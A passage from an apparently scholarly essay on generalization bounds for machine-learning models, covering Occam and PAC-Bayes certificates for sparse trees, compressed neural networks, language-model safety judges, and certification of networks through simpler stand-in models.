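Dropping the constant $\rho$ and dividing by $1-2\rho$ shows that this is the same as using clean labels with a penalty of $\lambda/(1-2\rho)$ per leaf. With a penalty of one point and 25% noise, an extra leaf must cut the clean-label error by two points to be worthwhile. The best tree therefore stays the same size or gets smaller.

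However, Boner and colleagues also prove that if the tree gets smaller, it fits the clean data less well. Their theorem describes how far a developer with a fixed penalty will simplify, but does not show that simplifying preserves accuracy. It also concerns the average over all possible flips, which they approximated by combining 250 noisy copies of each data set, whereas a developer in practice has only one. In their experiments, the number of leaves fell roughly as the formula predicts, and accuracy on test records with the original labels remained stable.

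### How many leaves a tree needs

The most direct evidence for the fourth premise comes from conference slides by Boner and colleagues, which list how many leaves sparse trees needed to reach "black-box accuracy" on four rearrest data sets and four credit data sets. The last two columns of the table give the Occam bound for trees of these sizes, assuming 1,000 possible questions, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$.

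| Data set | Task | Leaves | Description length | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | credit | 4 | 41 bits | 4.0 points |
| Australian | credit | 5 | 54 bits | 4.5 points |
| FICO | credit | 5 | 54 bits | 4.5 points |
| Give Me Some Credit | credit | 5 | 54 bits | 4.5 points |
| COMPAS | rearrest | 5 | 54 bits | 4.5 points |
| Amsterdam | rearrest | 7 | 80 bits | 5.4 points |
| Broward | rearrest | 9 | 106 bits | 6.2 points |
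| NIJ | rearrest | 10 | 119 bits | 6.5 points |

If trees this small match the best opaque models, the fourth premise holds for tasks of this kind, and the simple model gets the better guarantee unless the opaque one has an equally short description. But the slides don't name the opaque models or specify how close a tree had to come to count as a match. Rudin is also an author of all this work on Rashomon sets and noise, so the comparison would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

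One objection is that rearrest and credit data favour small models because they are so noisy. In the experiments by Boner and colleagues, no tree reached 75% accuracy on any of the four rearrest data sets. They would agree that noise is the reason, and they chose these fields because the decisions matter. The objection doesn't matter to an authority that approves risk scores for parole, but it does matter if somebody cites the same evidence to support small models for flight computers.

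Noise also depends on what the developer measures. An outcome that looks random given ten columns may be predictable given a thousand, or given a continuous heart trace. Boner and colleagues advise policymakers to assume that current methods are already close to the best possible accuracy "for these types of data". This advice doesn't address whether other types of data would help, or whether a small model could use them. The Swedish network outperformed SAPS 3, which suggests that opaque models can sometimes be more accurate even on hospital records, although a sparse model optimised on the same patients might have narrowed the difference.

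### Where opaque models lead

Rudin limits her claim to certain kinds of data. In 2018 she described images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm affects performance, because the data arrive as raw pixels or sound files. In her 2025 essay, she writes that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She thinks neural networks and boosting can make a huge difference on such problems, but not on noisy ones.

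Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Predicting a patient's survival from a chest X-ray involves both a noisy outcome and raw pixels. The noise reduces the better model's lead, but a short list of rules about single pixels will still do badly because no such list closely approximates what a network computes. The assumption that every good complex model has a simple neighbour fails here. Semenova and colleagues warn that their seven-level trees may not be suitable for estimating Rashomon sets on images.

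For images, Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. She reports that networks like the bird classifier are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. This supports the fourth premise if "interpretable" includes such models. It doesn't support the second premise, because the description still has to include the network.

Tabular data can also favour complex models. Among the 38 data sets, Semenova and colleagues found very different results across the five methods on Eye State, which consists of electrical recordings from the scalp, and on Monks-2, an artificial puzzle. The rule in Monks-2 is that exactly two of six attributes take their first value. No linear model in those six yes-or-no features can express this rule, and a tree that tests one attribute at a time needs 41 leaves. A developer who had included "exactly two of these six" among her conditions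 could have written it as a single rule. Whether an accurate small model exists therefore depends partly on which conditions the developer thought of beforehand.

Few of the 38 data sets had more than a few dozen features, so they provide little evidence about tables with very many features. For a new task, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several kinds of algorithm. If all of them perform about equally well on new data, a search for a small model is likely to succeed. If their performance differs, the developer may have good reason to choose a complex model.

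Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An authority could then weigh the difference in accuracy against the difference in the bound's penalty, given the number of records. But finding the best sparse model is computationally hard, and a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to search thoroughly, so the authority would also have to check the search.

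## Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

The third premise is that opaque networks lack the short descriptions that sparse scores and rule lists have. Suppose a developer who doubts this trains a network with a million weights, sets 99% of them to zero, and finds that the network works about as well as before. The 10,000 remaining weights take 80,000 bits at 8 bits each. As with a sparse linear model, the code must also specify their positions, which takes another 80,800 bits, for a total of about 161,000 bits.

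With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the Occam penalty for that description is 106 percentage points. If the pruned network makes no training errors, solving the zero-error inequality exactly lowers the bound on its true error to 89%, which is still worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten points between training and true error would require about 5.6 million examples or a description of at most 1,440 bits, enough for 60 nonzero weights out of the million. Sparsity on this scale doesn't give a useful bound, and the researchers who have certified large networks found shorter descriptions by other means.

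### How a compression bound works

The developer first fixes everything she can before seeing the data: the network's layout, its starting weights $\theta_0$ and the seed of a random number generator. She then restricts training to a few directions. Instead of adjusting a million weights freely, she adjusts a short list of numbers $w$ and sets

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where the seed determines the matrix $P$. Each number in $w$ moves all the weights at once. The finished network has a million nonzero weights, but nobody has to write them down, because a decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$. If $w$ contains 1,000 numbers at 4 bits each, the description takes 4,000 bits, and the penalty for 50,000 examples falls from 106 points to 17.

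Next she rounds the numbers to a few levels (quantisation). This can help even a network trained in the ordinary way. With 181,075 training patients, the 10,586 weights in the middle of the Swedish mortality network give a penalty of 81 points at 32 bits each and 28 points at 4 bits each. As with a linear model, she has to measure the training error again after rounding. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) rounded 60 very small updates to language models. The training loss rose by an average of 0.4 points at 4 bits per number and 6.5 points at 2 bits.

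A prefix code then encodes the rounded numbers, giving common levels short codewords. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, encoded updates of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. At 3 bits per number, an update takes 11,952 bits. In their programming model, more than 80% of the numbers had the same near-zero level, so a better code needed only 3,342 bits. They added 80 bits for the values of the five levels and 4 bits for the number of levels, which they had chosen from ten options after seeing the results. The Occam bound uses the total description length and the rounded model's training error.

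Language models need two more steps. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the right token a probability close to zero. Smoothing fixes that by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

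$$p_s = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss is at most 15.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.01 nats.

The other difficulty is that neighbouring tokens are not independent. One remedy is to treat each document as a single example, which wastes most of the data. Another is to go through the text one token at a time. Given everything that came before, the actual loss on the next token differs from its expected loss by an amount that averages zero, and there are inequalities like Hoeffding's that need only this property. The version that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, adapt from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* is

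$$R_s \le \hat R + C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt 2)\sqrt C, \qquad C = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(|K|/\delta)}{D}.$$

Here $R_s$ is the risk of the smoothed model, $\hat R$ the training loss before smoothing, $L$ the description length and $D$ the number of tokens. $\Sigma$ depends on how much the losses vary, and $K$ is a fixed grid of settings for a constant in the proof. Apart from a negligible term, $C$ is the description length per training token.

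The risk in this theorem is an average over the contexts that occur in the training text, with only the next token newly sampled. With billions of tokens, this risk may be close to the loss on new documents, but inferring that loss from it requires a further assumption.

### From handwritten digits to language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a network with about 471,000 weights and only 55,000 training images. The network was trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They placed a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and made it as wide as they could without losing much accuracy, since a wide distribution is closer to the prior. The bound on the randomised network's error was 16.1%, and its measured test error was 3.4%. When they trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%, as it should be.

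Sanjeev Arora and three colleagues argued in 2018 that trained networks can be compressed because they damp noise added to their inner layers. Their bounds improved on earlier ones but remained vacuous. In the same year Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed a network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and proved that its error was at most 96.5%. This bound was barely informative, since random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

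Sanae Lotfi and colleagues combined random directions with quantisation in 2022 and obtained much tighter bounds for image networks. In 2023 they turned to language models, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and trains a correction made from two thin matrices. They further restricted this correction to random directions. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the certified loss was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a uniform guess. That bound treated documents as the independent examples. In 2024 they based the bound on the number of tokens instead, which gave non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* improved the theorem in 2025 and applied it to language models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

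### Encoding what the network learned

Spending 4 bits on every weight is a problem because a larger network then always gets a longer description. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute use about 20 training tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, this makes $C$ equal to 0.139, and with the GPT-2 vocabulary the term $C\ln V$ alone adds 1.5 nats to the certified loss.

Qiu and colleagues encode the training process instead. The obvious code is the compressed training data, because anyone who has the data and the starting weights can repeat the training. This code is long because most of the information in a text is detail that the network never retains. For a network with 100 million weights, it was longer than the uncompressed weights at 32 bits each.

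Requential coding trains two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real text in the normal way. The student trains only on text it generates itself, selected using the teacher. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a shared random seed. An acceptance rule picks one so that the accepted batch has exactly the same distribution as one sampled from the teacher. The code records only that batch's number. A decoder with the student's starting weights and the seed can regenerate the batch, repeat the training step and continue to the next number without the teacher.

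If $P_t$ is the student and $Q_t$ the teacher at step $t$, the expected number of bits recorded is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t) + 2\log_2(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)) + 5.21,$$

with the divergence measured in bits. When the two networks agree, the first candidate will do and the step costs almost nothing. The description therefore grows with what the student has to learn from the teacher, however many weights it has.

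For networks trained on 20 tokens per weight, the description takes roughly one bit per weight, and less for larger networks. At one bit, $C$ is 0.035 and the $C\ln V$ term drops from 1.5 nats to 0.38. The gain is greatest when the data stay fixed and the network grows. Qiu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on two billion characters of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they split into single characters. The certified loss, which holds with 99% confidence, fell from 1.51 nats per character for 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for 247 million. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56. For the larger network, a code of 4 bits per weight would have added at least 1.56 nats to the training loss, which is more than the certified loss itself.

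With 20 characters per weight, the certified loss of the 247-million-weight student was 0.26 nats above its measured training loss. The bound also gives sensible results when the developer reuses data. In a run that went through the same 100 million tokens several times, the bound was best after about one pass, because the penalty then rose faster than the training loss fell.

In another experiment on web text, with networks of a few tens of millions to a billion weights, larger networks needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. This contradicts the usual assumption behind the third premise, that more weights mean a longer description. The descriptions are still far longer than a rule list's, at roughly 100 million bits for a network with 100 million weights. They give useful bounds only because the training text runs to billions of tokens, and no hospital has billions of patients.

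An assessor would also have trouble checking the description, because nobody has produced it. Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without running the encoder. At one bit per weight, a network with 100 million weights trained for about 3,800 steps needs an average of 26,000 bits per step, so the encoder would have to search roughly $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates each time. Splitting each batch into small blocks makes the search feasible but lengthens the code. The theorem only requires that a short code exists, and they show that its actual length should be within 1% of the calculated length with 99% probability. To confirm the length, an assessor would have to train both networks again.

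### Small updates to a large model

Descriptions become far shorter if the developer starts from a network that someone else trained on other data. The pre-trained network is then part of the decoder, like the list of a million arbitrary networks, so only the changes to it need to be encoded.

Lamb and colleagues did this for judges, language models that read a prompt and a response and decide whether the response is safe. Their starting points were five existing judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. To adapt a weight matrix $W_0$, they used a method called TinyLoRA:

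$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W_0$, and a seed generates the matrices $P_i$. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which all the matrices in a layer share. With one number per layer, the largest Llama Guard judge has 32 numbers to learn, or 64 bits at 2 bits each. Converting the rounded numbers back to real values requires a scale. Storing a 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, so the whole network shares one scale. The update then takes 80 bits, plus a little overhead for the seed and the length.

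An 80-bit update to an 8-billion-weight network therefore has about the same penalty as the 93-bit decision tree with eight leaves. The table gives the results under the 0–1 loss with 95% confidence. Each range covers the five judges.

| Data set | Training examples | Certified error | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
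| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

On BeaverTails, every certified value was within two points of the measured error. Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the squared difference between a judge's probability and the outcome. On BeaverTails, the certified scores ranged from 0.129 to 0.160 and the measured scores from 0.122 to 0.147.

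The best level of compression depends on the amount of data. Going from 4 bits per number to 2 shortens the 32-number update by 64 bits. Under the simple Occam formula, this shortening tightens the bound by 6.3 points with 792 examples but only 0.3 points with 300,567, while rounding reduces accuracy equally in both cases. In the experiments, 2 bits gave better certificates on average for the two small data sets and 4 bits for the two large ones.

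The short description reduces accuracy somewhat. Ordinary LoRA updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and their bounds were vacuous on all four data sets, but the judges with those updates made fewer errors. On Egida they were wrong in 8.7% to 11.2% of cases, three to nine percentage points less often than the judges with tiny updates. Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight, which is fair for some of their data sets but not for Egida, where two of the judges made about twice as many errors with tiny updates. An authority that went by the certificate alone would choose the less accurate judge. It faces the same trade-off when choosing between a rule list and an ensemble of trees.

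Zhu and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes correct answers more likely. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. They first trained a teacher on the task with an ordinary LoRA update, then trained a student with 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network to imitate it. The bound remains valid because it covers the final model however the developer found it. Training the small update without a teacher gave bounds that were 15% worse on average.

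A model like this samples its answers at random, so it can get the same problem right on one run and wrong on another. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise from a fixed distribution to every candidate's score and picking the highest. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so they can treat it as part of the example, which makes the answer a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model. The bound then applies to accuracy averaged over both the problems and the noise.

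They estimated training accuracy from 4,096 problems with 64 answers each. The last column of the table works out their formula at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training problems | Description length | Gap below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
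| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

About 2.2 points in every row come from checking only 4,096 problems. In all four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was between 9 and 51 points higher than the measured accuracy of the model before training. For database queries, the paper also reports the reward used in training, which runs from −1 for a malformed query to 1 for a correct one. The certified value is 0.56, compared with 0.64 measured for the student and 0.04 for the original model. The gap of 0.08 between the certified and measured values for the student looks too small, because the formula gives about 0.12 if the reward was estimated from 4,096 problems, as in the other evaluations.

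A developer can also keep the weights fixed and search for a good prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats the prompt as the model to be described and uses a language model as the prior, so natural-sounding prompts have short descriptions. They optimised prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash on ETHOS, a set of online comments. Before scoring each prompt, they told the language model that the task was to classify hate speech. Under that prior, "Is this hate speech?" has a description of 25 bits. This prompt was wrong on 13.1% of 160 training comments and 11.2% of test comments, and its certified error was at most 46.8% with 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, found by searching for accuracy alone, had a training error of 8.7% but a description of 120 bits and a test error of 14.1%. The test errors are too close to establish which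 prompt is better.

Madras and colleagues concede that their bound isn't low enough to be useful. Their arithmetic is also slightly off, since they report 46.8% for the best prompt but their printed formula gives 61%. Halving the formula's last term gives 46.8%. The sharper kl inequality gives about 37% for the same data, so 46.8% is still a valid bound if the 160 comments count as a fixed sample. That condition may not hold, because the search tested promising prompts on more comments than the others. According to Madras and colleagues, Akinwande and co-workers obtained bounds within a few points of the test error in 2023, using prompts for image classification and far more data.

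The third premise is therefore false as a general claim about opaque models, but it still reasonably describes a network that a hospital trains from scratch on its own records. With 181,075 patients, guaranteeing a gap of at most five points requires describing the entire network in about 1,300 bits, and none of these results shows that a mortality network can be made that small without losing its accuracy.

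### Whether any such bound can be tight

Michael Gastpar and three colleagues proved in 2023 that, when models are flexible enough to fit any labels, no bound computed only from the training data and the trained model can be close to the true risk for every learning method and every population. For example, if the true rule for labelling patients is drawn at random from all possible rules, a network that fits its training sample perfectly will still be wrong about roughly half of new patients. But each such network is always right in some other population. A bound that depends only on the sample and the network is the same in both cases. To be valid in the first, it generally has to be at least 50%, which is far too high for the second, where the network's true risk is zero. They also showed that letting the bound depend on the learning method doesn't remove the problem for methods that learn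 some tasks well.

This is a serious objection to seeking one formula that explains why networks generalise, but it has less force against a certificate. An Occam bound is valid for every population but low only where a model with a short code fits. There are at most $2^{1000}$ models with 1,000-bit codes, compared with $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to label 10,000 patients. If the labels are coin flips, the chance that any of those models fits them perfectly is at most $2^{-9000}$. A low bound is therefore evidence that the labels are not coin flips. The theorem implies that the bound will be useless in most conceivable populations, but the assessor computes it for one model and one data set and can see whether it is low.

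### Which network the certificate covers

Most of these guarantees do not apply to the network the developer first trained. The 2017 bound covers a network whose weights are randomly perturbed and redrawn for each prediction. The original network had a test error of 1.8%, about half that of the randomised one, but no guarantee. The bounds for language models cover smoothed versions, which would occasionally produce a token picked at random from the whole vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues certify the student and point out that their code does not describe the teacher.

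The bound on the judges' error rate applies to the whole system, including the pre-trained network, although the description covers only the update. Lamb and colleagues certified the rounded judge, so a company that installs the more accurate LoRA judge has no certificate. The guarantee also lapses if anyone changes the model that writes the responses, its settings or the prompts it receives. A guarantee for an optimised prompt likewise lapses if the provider updates the underlying language model.

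The pre-trained network also has to be independent of the training sample, so it may have learned from similar data but not from the same examples. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the judges' training data, which is weaker than knowing that they were not. The risk is greater for the mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues used, because those problems come from a collection that was public before Qwen3.5 was released. If the base model had been trained on them, it would depend on the sample, and a code that counts no bits for the base model would no longer give a valid bound. An assessor who can't inspect the pre-training data has to rely on the developer's statement that it doesn't include the training sample.

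In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave a reason to think that the same kind of bound sometimes cannot be applied directly to the original network. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. The spheres had slightly different radii and were in 1,000-dimensional space. The trained network classified new points well. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified essentially all the moved points, because its boundary bent around the particular points it was trained on.

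The moved points form a sample exactly as likely as the original. If we double $\delta$, the Occam bound holds in both directions, so with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model's error on the sample differs from its risk by at most its penalty. The trained network's error on the moved sample is about 100% and its risk is close to zero, so for the bound to hold there, its penalty must be close to 100 percentage points. Since the penalty depends only on the length of the codeword, no code fixed in advance can regularly give such networks short descriptions. With 10,000 examples, the description must have almost 29,000 bits.

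Nagarajan and Kolter concluded more broadly that uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for all models in a class at once, may be unable to explain why deep networks generalise. The non-vacuous certificates are consistent with their result because they apply to altered networks. Rounding the weights or training in only a few directions can remove the traces of individual training points that made the original network fail on the moved sample, while largely preserving its accuracy on new points. But a developer who wants to install the original network has to show separately that it seldom disagrees with the compressed one.

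## Certifying a network through a simpler stand-in

A developer can extend the guarantee from a compressed network to the original by measuring how often the two give different answers. The same method works with another model, such as a rule list, in place of the compressed network.

### Risk plus disagreement

Let $f$ be the network and $h$ the stand-in, a model with a good bound of its own. If the network is wrong about a patient and the stand-in gives the same answer, the stand-in is wrong too. Every error by the network is therefore either an error by the stand-in or a case where the two disagree, so

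$$R(f) \le R(h) + P\,[\,f(x) \neq h(x)\,].$$

The last term does not include the outcome $y$, so the developer can estimate it from patients whose outcomes are not yet known, as long as she trained neither model on their data.

Suppose the stand-in is a five-rule list that has a 56-bit description and misclassifies 12% of 100,000 training records. If she splits $\delta = 0.05$ equally between the two terms, the Occam bound on the list's risk is 13.5%. On 10,000 new patients without outcomes, the list and the network disagree on 300. The exact binomial bound limits their disagreement rate to 3.4%, so the network's risk is at most 16.8%. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or how she trained it.

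Suppose the network is right about 250 of those 300 patients. Its error rate is then two percentage points lower than the list's, or about 10% if the list's is 12%. But the bound has to count all 300 as network errors, because without outcomes nobody can tell which model was right.

This has an awkward consequence. The network's certificate can never be better than the stand-in's, even if the network is much more accurate. Two models whose error rates differ by two points must also disagree on at least 2% of cases, so if the network is the better model, the right-hand side of the inequality is at least

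$$R(f) + 2\,[\,R(h) - R(f)\,].$$

The developer pays twice for whatever accuracy the stand-in lacks. An authority that compared only the two certificates would choose the rule list.

When the network moves to a new hospital, the developer can measure the disagreement between the network and the list there without waiting for outcomes, but the bound on the list's risk still refers to the old population.

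### Certificates for unaltered networks

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, used this inequality to certify networks without changing them. They trained one network to read handwritten digits from MNIST and another to sort the small colour photographs in CIFAR10 into ten classes. For each task they set aside a fifth of the available training images, about 10,800 digits and 9,000 photographs, and ignored the labels. They counted how many of these images the network and its stand-in classified differently, then applied Langford's exact binomial bound.

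One way they obtained stand-ins was sample compression, which trains a second network on a small subset of the training images. Anyone who has the full training set can reproduce this network from a list of the images in the subset, so the list serves as its description. Naming 1,000 images out of 43,200, for example, takes about 6,900 bits. The bound counts the stand-in's errors only on the images outside the subset. If the developer picks the subset at random without looking at the images, the bound needs no penalty for the choice, and the remaining images are a test set for the stand-in. An algorithm called Pick-To-Learn instead chooses the images during training.

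The other stand-ins came from compressing weights and from PAC-Bayes. For these, Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, then used the rest to train a small update or a distribution over the weights. The table gives their upper limits on the original network's error, which hold with 99% confidence.

| How they certified the stand-in | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
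| Pick-To-Learn subset | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Best other subset method | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Compressed update | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured test error of the network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Two earlier kinds of bound that also apply to unaltered networks did far worse. One, which divides the input space into regions, gave 86.6% and 90.6%, while random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time. The other, which depends on the size of the weights, exceeded 300 million percent even for the digits.

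For the photographs, the stand-in's lower accuracy loosened the certificate. The compressed stand-in had a test error of 15.0% and a certified error of 20.2%. Disagreement between the two networks added 14.9 points, so the original network was certified at 35.1%, although its test error was 5.8%. Even with unlimited data, the gap in accuracy between the two networks would have kept the certificate above 24%.

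Occam's razor contributes little to the best results. The random-subset method has no penalty for description length. The compressed update for photographs took only about 30 bytes, but it modified a network already trained on half the training set. Bazinet and colleagues note that the update improved this network only marginally, if at all, so the low certified error came mostly from the earlier training. If the 9,000 photographs had been labelled, testing the original network on them directly would have bounded its error at about 6.5%. The method is therefore most useful when unlabelled cases are plentiful and labels are expensive.

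Comparing the two models' final answers isn't enough when the loss depends on their probabilities, so Bazinet and colleagues prove a second theorem. It uses the average distance between the models' probabilities, multiplied by a constant that bounds how fast the loss can change. This still needs no labels. But for the logarithmic loss usually used in training, the constant is so large that the bound is vacuous, so they use a version that needs labelled data instead.

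They tried the label-free version on two language models trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. They trained the stand-ins to imitate the original models on the same reviews they used to measure the disagreement. Because the choice of stand-in then depended on the data, they had to apply the union bound to the disagreement as well, which meant counting the description length twice. For DistilBERT, the smaller model, the certified loss was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the figures were 0.152 and 0.010.

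The inequality can also be useful when neither model has a good bound. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of the two review classifiers to 4 bits. Using the best rounding method for each, they certified that the original and rounded versions disagreed on at most about 2% of reviews. A developer who replaces one version with the other therefore knows that the error rate can rise by at most about two percentage points, even without a useful limit on the error rate itself.

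### Sparse features inside a language model

The stand-ins so far are mostly neural networks, which are as hard to interpret as the originals. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to find features inside the network that are often easier to interpret than individual nodes. This auxiliary network represents one layer's activations (the numbers its nodes pass on) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those features.

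Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, build a stand-in by running a language model $M$ with one layer's activations replaced by the rebuilt ones. The dictionary has $m$ features, and each input may use at most 64 of them. They run the model on a set of calibration texts and collect every feature that appears. These $P$ features form a pool $G$, and the stand-in $h_G$ may use no others. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $N$ test sequences,

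$$R(M) \le \hat R(h_G) + \hat\epsilon + B\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{C + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{2N}}\right), \qquad C = P\ln\frac{em}{P}.$$

Here $\hat R(h_G)$ is the stand-in's measured loss, $\hat\epsilon$ is the average difference in loss caused by rebuilding the activations, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The assumption about the pool enters through $\eta$, the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the pool. The quantity $C$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the number of pools of size $P$, so the first square root is an Occam penalty for choosing the pool.

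For GPT-2 Small, with 70,000 test sequences of 32 tokens each, the bound on the loss was 14.84 bits per token. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would give a loss of 15.62. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound was 13.60, compared with 17.97 for a uniform guess. Both bounds are for smoothed models that give half their weight to a uniform guess, which can raise the loss by up to one bit.

The pool is hardly sparse, with 24,399 of GPT-2's 24,576 features. For a pool this size, the formula $P\ln(em/P)$ gives 24,575, practically the same as for a pool containing every feature. But only one pool contains every feature, so its true penalty is zero. The natural logarithm of the exact number of pools of size 24,399 is about 1,046, and using it reduces the penalty from 7.0 bits to 1.4 and the whole bound to about 9.3. The original figure of 14.84 therefore reflects the loose approximation more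 than the model's complexity.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen language model would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 sequences, it would add only about 0.08 bits to the measured loss. They defend their own bound as a structural explanation of why the model generalises. However, the theorem assumes the model is fixed before the test, so it does not explain how training produced a model that generalises.

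In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask the narrower question of whether the rebuilt layer preserves enough of the model's behaviour to certify the original. The calibration texts are separate from the test, so the pool is fixed before the test begins, and the main theorem has no penalty for choosing it. They keep the penalty, now counted exactly, as an optional stress test. The table gives their results in bits per token, with 95% confidence.

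| Model | Test sequences | Measured loss | Direct bound | Through the stand-in | With pool penalty | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The sample sizes are the smallest at which the bound with the pool penalty beat a uniform guess. In the earlier paper, Gemma-2B needed fewer sequences than GPT-2 to reach that point, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took this as a sign that larger models learn more compressible structures. Here the order is reversed, and they caution that the models, autoencoders and layers all differ.

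In Llama-3-8B, the bound depends heavily on the layer where the autoencoder is inserted. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of test data would bring the bound below the loss of a uniform guess. At layer 30, the stand-in's loss was 6.21 bits, compared with 5.29 for the original, and the two had the same most likely next token 67% of the time. At layer 20 this fell to 36%, yet with 450,000 test sequences the bound still beat a uniform guess. Beating a uniform guess is therefore weak evidence that the stand-in behaves like the original model.

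Some of the assumptions can be measured. Both papers estimate $\eta$ on test data. For Llama-3-8B, the estimate fell from 25% to 0.3% as the calibration text grew from 0.28 to 2.24 million tokens. The first paper leaves out the sampling error in $\eta$, which would add roughly 0.1 bits to the bound, and the second includes it. Both also assume that the test sequences are independent draws and that neither the language model nor the autoencoder was trained on them. The assumption about training is hard to verify because the test text comes from C4, a public collection of the kind of web pages that language models train on.

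### What passes from the stand-in to the network

An error bound on the stand-in carries over to the network once the disagreement term is added, and so does any other limit on the stand-in's predictions. Suppose a rule list provably never predicts survival for patients with a certain combination of symptoms. Whenever the network predicts survival for such a patient, it disagrees with the list, so in the earlier example this happens for at most 3.4% of all patients. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the list. If only 2% of patients have those symptoms, the network could predict survival for every one of them and still be within the limit.

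The list's reasons for a prediction do not carry over to the network. The list might predict death because a patient is old and has low blood pressure, while the network makes the same prediction because the record mentions a particular ward. Their predictions could agree for years and then diverge when the hospital reorganises its wards.

Rudin makes a similar objection to explaining opaque models with simpler ones. She argues that an explanation can't match the original everywhere, because then nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user has little reason to trust the rest. Even a model with almost identical predictions may use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica accused of depending on race, partly because race mattered in a linear model fitted to its scores. Rudin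 replies that the score may depend on age in a non-linear way, which a linear model would represent wrongly, so the analysis does not establish that COMPAS uses race.

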